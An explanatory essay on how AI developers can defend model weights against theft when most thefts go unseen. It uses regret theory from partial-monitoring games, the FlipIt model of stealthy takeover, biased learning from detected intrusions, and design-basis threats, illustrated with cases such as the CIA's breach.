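| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defenses bought, one chance only | Rounds with an attack | Defenses bought at the start, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
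| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

When uncertainty is moderate, the defender that can wait buys fewer defenses at first and suffers more attacks. But it wastes less money on threats that never materialize, so its return on security spending rises from 31% to 53%. When uncertainty is high, a defender with only one chance gives up because it can't tell which threats to block.

British banks had to adapt in this way after they replaced signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals began using cloned cards at cash machines abroad and buying goods without presenting a card. Fraud without a card present rose far more than the banks had forecast, and many banks responded with devices that check PINs for online purchases. They could respond to each new method because every fraud left a disputed payment or a missing sum.

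If a defender notices each attack only with probability d, an attacker can use the same weak link 1/d times on average before the defender repairs it. In Böhme and Moore's model, the defender would lose an average of $25,000 through that link if d is 1 and $250,000 if d is 0.1. If d is zero, the defender learns nothing in later rounds and might as well make all its decisions at the start, as in the table's one-chance columns. With moderate uncertainty, it should then buy 12 defenses instead of 9, so knowing that it won't see attacks can be a reason for a defender to spend more in advance.

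When uncertainty is high, the same defender should buy no protection, which supports the pessimistic view. But that result assumes a loss of only $25,000 per attack, and a larger loss would probably justify some protection. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own costs, though they note that governments may need to intervene if poor security harms other people, as a stolen AI model could.

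### A game without feedback

In a simpler game, the defender chooses each round between paying 1 to be safe and paying nothing but losing 10 if thieves strike. It never gets any sign of whether they struck.

| | Thieves strike | No thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for safety | Costs 1 | Costs 1 |
| Pay nothing | Costs 10 | Costs 0 |

The standard measure of success in such games is regret, the difference between the defender's total cost and the cost of the single choice that would have been best in every round. Suppose that thieves strike either in every round or in none, and that the defender pays for safety in a share q of the rounds. If there are no thieves, the best choice was to pay nothing, so the average regret per round is q. If thieves always strike, the best choice was to pay every time, and the average regret is

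q + 10(1 − q) − 1 = 9(1 − q)

The defender doesn't know which case it is in, so it does best to make the two regrets equal. They are equal when q is 0.9, and the regret in either case is then 0.9 per round, or 900 after 1,000 rounds. Changing the mix over time doesn't help, because the defender sees nothing it could use to decide whether to pay for protection more or less often. If it could see thefts, it would learn which case it is in from a single unprotected round.

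Games like this belong to the theory of partial monitoring, which studies repeated decisions when the feedback may not reveal the loss. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) sorted nearly all such games with two possible outcomes into four classes by how fast regret must grow in the worst case. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for games with any finite number of choices and outcomes.

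| Class | Growth of regret over T rounds | After 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | None | 0 | One choice is always at least as good as the others |
| Easy | √T | 100 | An orchard tastes some apples to find out whether they are rotten |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 460 | A spam filter can ask the user for the right answer |
| Hopeless | T | 10,000 | A defender never learns whether thieves struck |

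The classes differ in how much loss the learner must accept to get information. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains that this loss is small in an easy game and large in a hard one. Tasting an apple ruins it for sale, but tasting is the right choice if the apple is rotten, so the orchard sometimes gets its information without any loss. Asking the user about an email always adds as much loss as misclassifying it, so asking helps only through what the filter learns. In a hopeless game, the learner can't get the information it needs, however much loss it accepts.

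One source of information is enough to move the theft game out of the hopeless class. Suppose the defender can also leave the weights unprotected for a round and pay 2 for an audit that shows whether thieves struck. This is never the best choice for that round, because keeping the weights safe costs only 1. Yet by Antos and colleagues' theorem, adding this option makes the game hard rather than hopeless. The defender can run audits in a small and shrinking share of the rounds and use the results in all the others. A developer's audit, however, may find the traces of ordinary criminals and miss those of a state.

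### Hopeless to learn, but not to defend

In the theory, "hopeless" means that the defender can't learn which choice is best, but it can still protect itself. A defender that pays for safety in every round never loses anything to a thief, and its regret is at most 1 per round, only slightly more than the 0.9 of the best mix. One that never pays risks a regret of 9 per round. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* points out more generally that strategies can differ in how much regret they accumulate in a hopeless game, even though none can stop it from growing in proportion to time.

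The best mix by this measure may also be the wrong one for model weights. It leaves them unprotected in one round out of ten, so thieves who strike every round have a 65% chance of getting at least one copy within ten rounds. If the first copy does most of the damage, a defender should protect the weights in the remaining tenth of rounds too.

Regret is a demanding standard because it compares the defender with someone who knew the future. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) mentions another definition of regret for hopeless games that measures the learner against an objective it can achieve. A natural objective in the theft game is the lowest cost the defender can guarantee whatever thieves do. That cost is 1 per round, which the defender can guarantee by always paying.

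A developer can therefore improve its security without seeing a loss if it is willing to pay for that security anyway, although it will never find out whether it needed to. Missing feedback prevents improvement only when the developer waits to see a loss before it pays. The claim that missing feedback defeats "even a developer willing to reform" is true only if "willing" means ready to respond to a breach.

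### When some thefts are seen

Real developers would probably notice some thefts. *Learning on the Edge* (Esposito, van der Hoeven and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a learner who sees the result of a choice only with probability ε. In the simplest cases, regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √(T/ε). Average regret per round is then proportional to 1/√(εT), so a learner who sees one result in ten needs ten times as many rounds to do as well as one who sees every result. At that rate, a developer that could learn enough in 8 years with perfect feedback would need 80. If the learner can expect to see only a handful of results in the whole period, regret again grows in proportion to time.

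The learner in this model can tell when a result has arrived, even if the result is that it lost nothing. A developer lacks this advantage because it never receives confirmation that no theft took place.

If the developer knows its detection probability d, it can correct for this. When d is 0.1, each detected theft stands for about ten real ones, and enough rounds will reveal how often thieves strike. If the developer doesn't know d, more rounds may not help. Consider two possible worlds for the theft game:

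| | Rounds in which thieves strike | Thefts noticed | Rounds with a detected theft | Average cost of paying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1% | 100% | 1% | 0.1 |
| World B | 20% | 5% | 1% | 2 |

Both worlds produce the same record, but paying 1 for safety is worthwhile only in World B. A defender who can't tell the worlds apart does best to pay about 53% of the time, and even then the average regret stays at 0.47 per round. Cohen, Hazan and Koren (2016), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs*, prove a related result, that an otherwise learnable problem can become unlearnable if the learner is never told which feedback was available.

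Two staged thefts would almost certainly show which world the developer was in, since staff would catch every attempt in World A and miss 19 out of 20 in World B.

### Acting without knowing who is in control

A defender can also plan for thefts that it doesn't expect to see. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) presents a game for this situation, designed partly in response to Aurora and similar attacks. Two players compete for a resource, such as a password or a server. Either can move at any time to take control, but neither can see who is in control until they move. Each player tries to hold the resource for as long as possible while limiting their moves, since each move carries a fixed penalty.

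For a defender, a move might be changing a password or reinstalling a server. Suppose an attacker steals a password every 60 days and the defender changes it every 30. On average, the attacker can use each stolen password for 15 days, so he is in control 25% of the time. If the defender changes the password daily, the attacker is in control for an average of half a day out of every 60, or less than 1% of the time.

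Frequent changes can also make an attacker give up. If stealing a password costs as much as five days of access are worth, an attacker who gets 15 days makes a profit, but one who gets half a day makes a loss. This works even if the defender never detects a theft. But the defender's own moves must be cheap, because when both sides move at regular intervals and choose their best rates, the side with the higher cost per move ends up with no net benefit.

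An attacker who can see when the defender last moved can defeat a fixed schedule by striking immediately after each move. Against such an attacker, van Dijk and colleagues recommend moving at random intervals, chosen so that the time since the last move doesn't help predict the next one. They also find that any feedback about the opponent helps a player, so monitoring is still worthwhile. Their main advice is to assume, when designing systems, that attackers will repeatedly take them over completely. They quote a senior NSA official who said the agency already assumed that intruders were inside parts of its systems.

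This approach suits passwords and keys better than model weights, because a developer can make a stolen password useless by changing it but can't cancel a copied model. Regular resets can still interrupt a slow theft. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who holds access for 15 days gets 150 gigabytes, so copying a 2-terabyte model would take about 13 break-ins. If daily resets cut that access to half a day, it would take about 400. These figures assume that each reset removes all of the thief's access. Resets would do little against someone who can copy the whole model in a few hours.

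Farhang and Grossklags, whose model builds on *FlipIt*, open with the 2014 hijacking of an Ethiopian Airlines flight by its co-pilot, who took it to Geneva. He told ground control what he had done, so detection was immediate, but the Swiss Air Force could not send an escort because it did not operate before 8 am. Even a defender that learns of an attack immediately needs to be ready to respond.

### Feedback that misleads

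The mathematical models assume a defender who knows what it can and can't see, but people often don't know this. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes between "kind" environments, where feedback is plentiful and accurate, and "wicked" ones, where it is poor, misleading or missing. Its example of a wicked environment is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He made his diagnoses by feeling patients' tongues, and his predictions always came true because his hands were spreading the disease from one patient to the next.

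The physician took good feedback as proof of his skill, and security managers can make a similar mistake. Suppose a company suffers 20 intrusions a year and notices 16 of them. It then cuts its monitoring budget, and the next year it suffers another 20 but notices only eight. The managers could conclude that attacks have halved and that the cut did no harm.

Hogarth and colleagues attribute such errors to a mismatch between the situation in which people learn and the one in which they apply what they learned. In one of their examples, a personnel manager wants to know whether a test predicts success at work, but sees only the performance of applicants who passed and were hired. A security team that learns only from detected intrusions has the same problem. More data may not help, because each new case is also an intrusion that was detected.

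People tend to assume that the cases they have seen resemble the ones they will face. Hogarth and colleagues offer no easy correction, since it is unclear even in principle how someone should adjust for missing observations. Managers at an AI developer may therefore take the absence of detected thefts as proof that their defenses work, which makes it more dangerous for them than for the defender in the theft game, who knows it is uninformative.

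### Defenses set from an assumed attacker

Some organizations protect themselves against attacks they have never experienced. Nuclear regulators, for example, define a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, including their weapons and any help from insiders. Inspectors can find that a plant falls short, and its operator can fix the problem, without anyone ever attacking it. RAND's five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop, apply the same idea to model weights.

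A developer's estimate of how often thieves strike can be less precise when the loss from a theft is larger compared with the price of protection. In the theft game, protection costs 1 and a theft costs 10. If thieves strike with probability p, an unprotected defender loses 10p on average, so the defender should pay for protection whenever p is above 10%. People who put the risk at 15% and at 90% should therefore make the same choice. If a theft cost 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.1%.

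Deciding where to spend the money is harder. Barth and colleagues describe a planner with a budget of 9 who believes that the attacker wants the largest profit. The planner spends everything on the more valuable of two targets, which leaves the attacker a profit of 1 at either. If the attacker instead wants the highest return on what he spends, this defense fails badly, because he can attack the undefended target at no cost. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by planning for theft over the network and leaving its disk drives unguarded. If the thefts went undetected, the developer wouldn't learn of its mistake from them.

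The approach also depends on who chooses the assumed attacker. Nuclear regulators choose one for the plant, but AI developers have largely chosen their own. Anthropic, for example, has treated the most sophisticated state attacks as out of scope. A developer can save money by assuming a weaker attacker, and it would not learn from an undetected theft that its assumption was too weak. An outside body would have less reason to underestimate the threat but could overestimate it, and a year without detected thefts would not prove that it had.

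### Borrowed experience

Exercises and other organizations' breaches can supply some of the feedback that a developer's own record lacks. Hogarth and Soyer found in experiments that people judged probabilities quite accurately after watching simulated outcomes, even in problems that people usually get wrong. Staged thefts could similarly help a security team judge the risk of theft, as long as the staged thieves resemble real ones. Other developers' breaches involve real thieves, and each additional victim is another chance of detection, but other developers can learn from a theft only if a victim notices it and tells them. Developers sometimes learn from each other, as Anthropic did when it searched its old test records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

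An organization can know about breaches elsewhere and still be slow to protect itself. The CIA had seen several other US agencies lose secrets before an employee took its hacking tools. Its task force wrote that the agency had moved "too slowly to put in place the safeguards that we knew were necessary". The CIA had been early to secure its main computer network, but individual units ran their own systems outside it and could decide whether and how strictly to police themselves.

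The task force attributed the slow spread of monitoring to resource choices and cultural resistance. It also found that no single officer had the power to ensure that every system was secure, so nobody was accountable for insecure systems. More evidence of danger would not have solved these problems, because the agency already knew which safeguards it needed.

But the same report gives some support to the idea that an organization needs to see its own loss before it acts. The task force called WikiLeaks' announcement a "wake-up call" and an opportunity to correct longstanding failures. The CIA had learned what to do from other agencies' breaches but had not acted quickly enough, and it produced this list of reforms only after its own breach became public.
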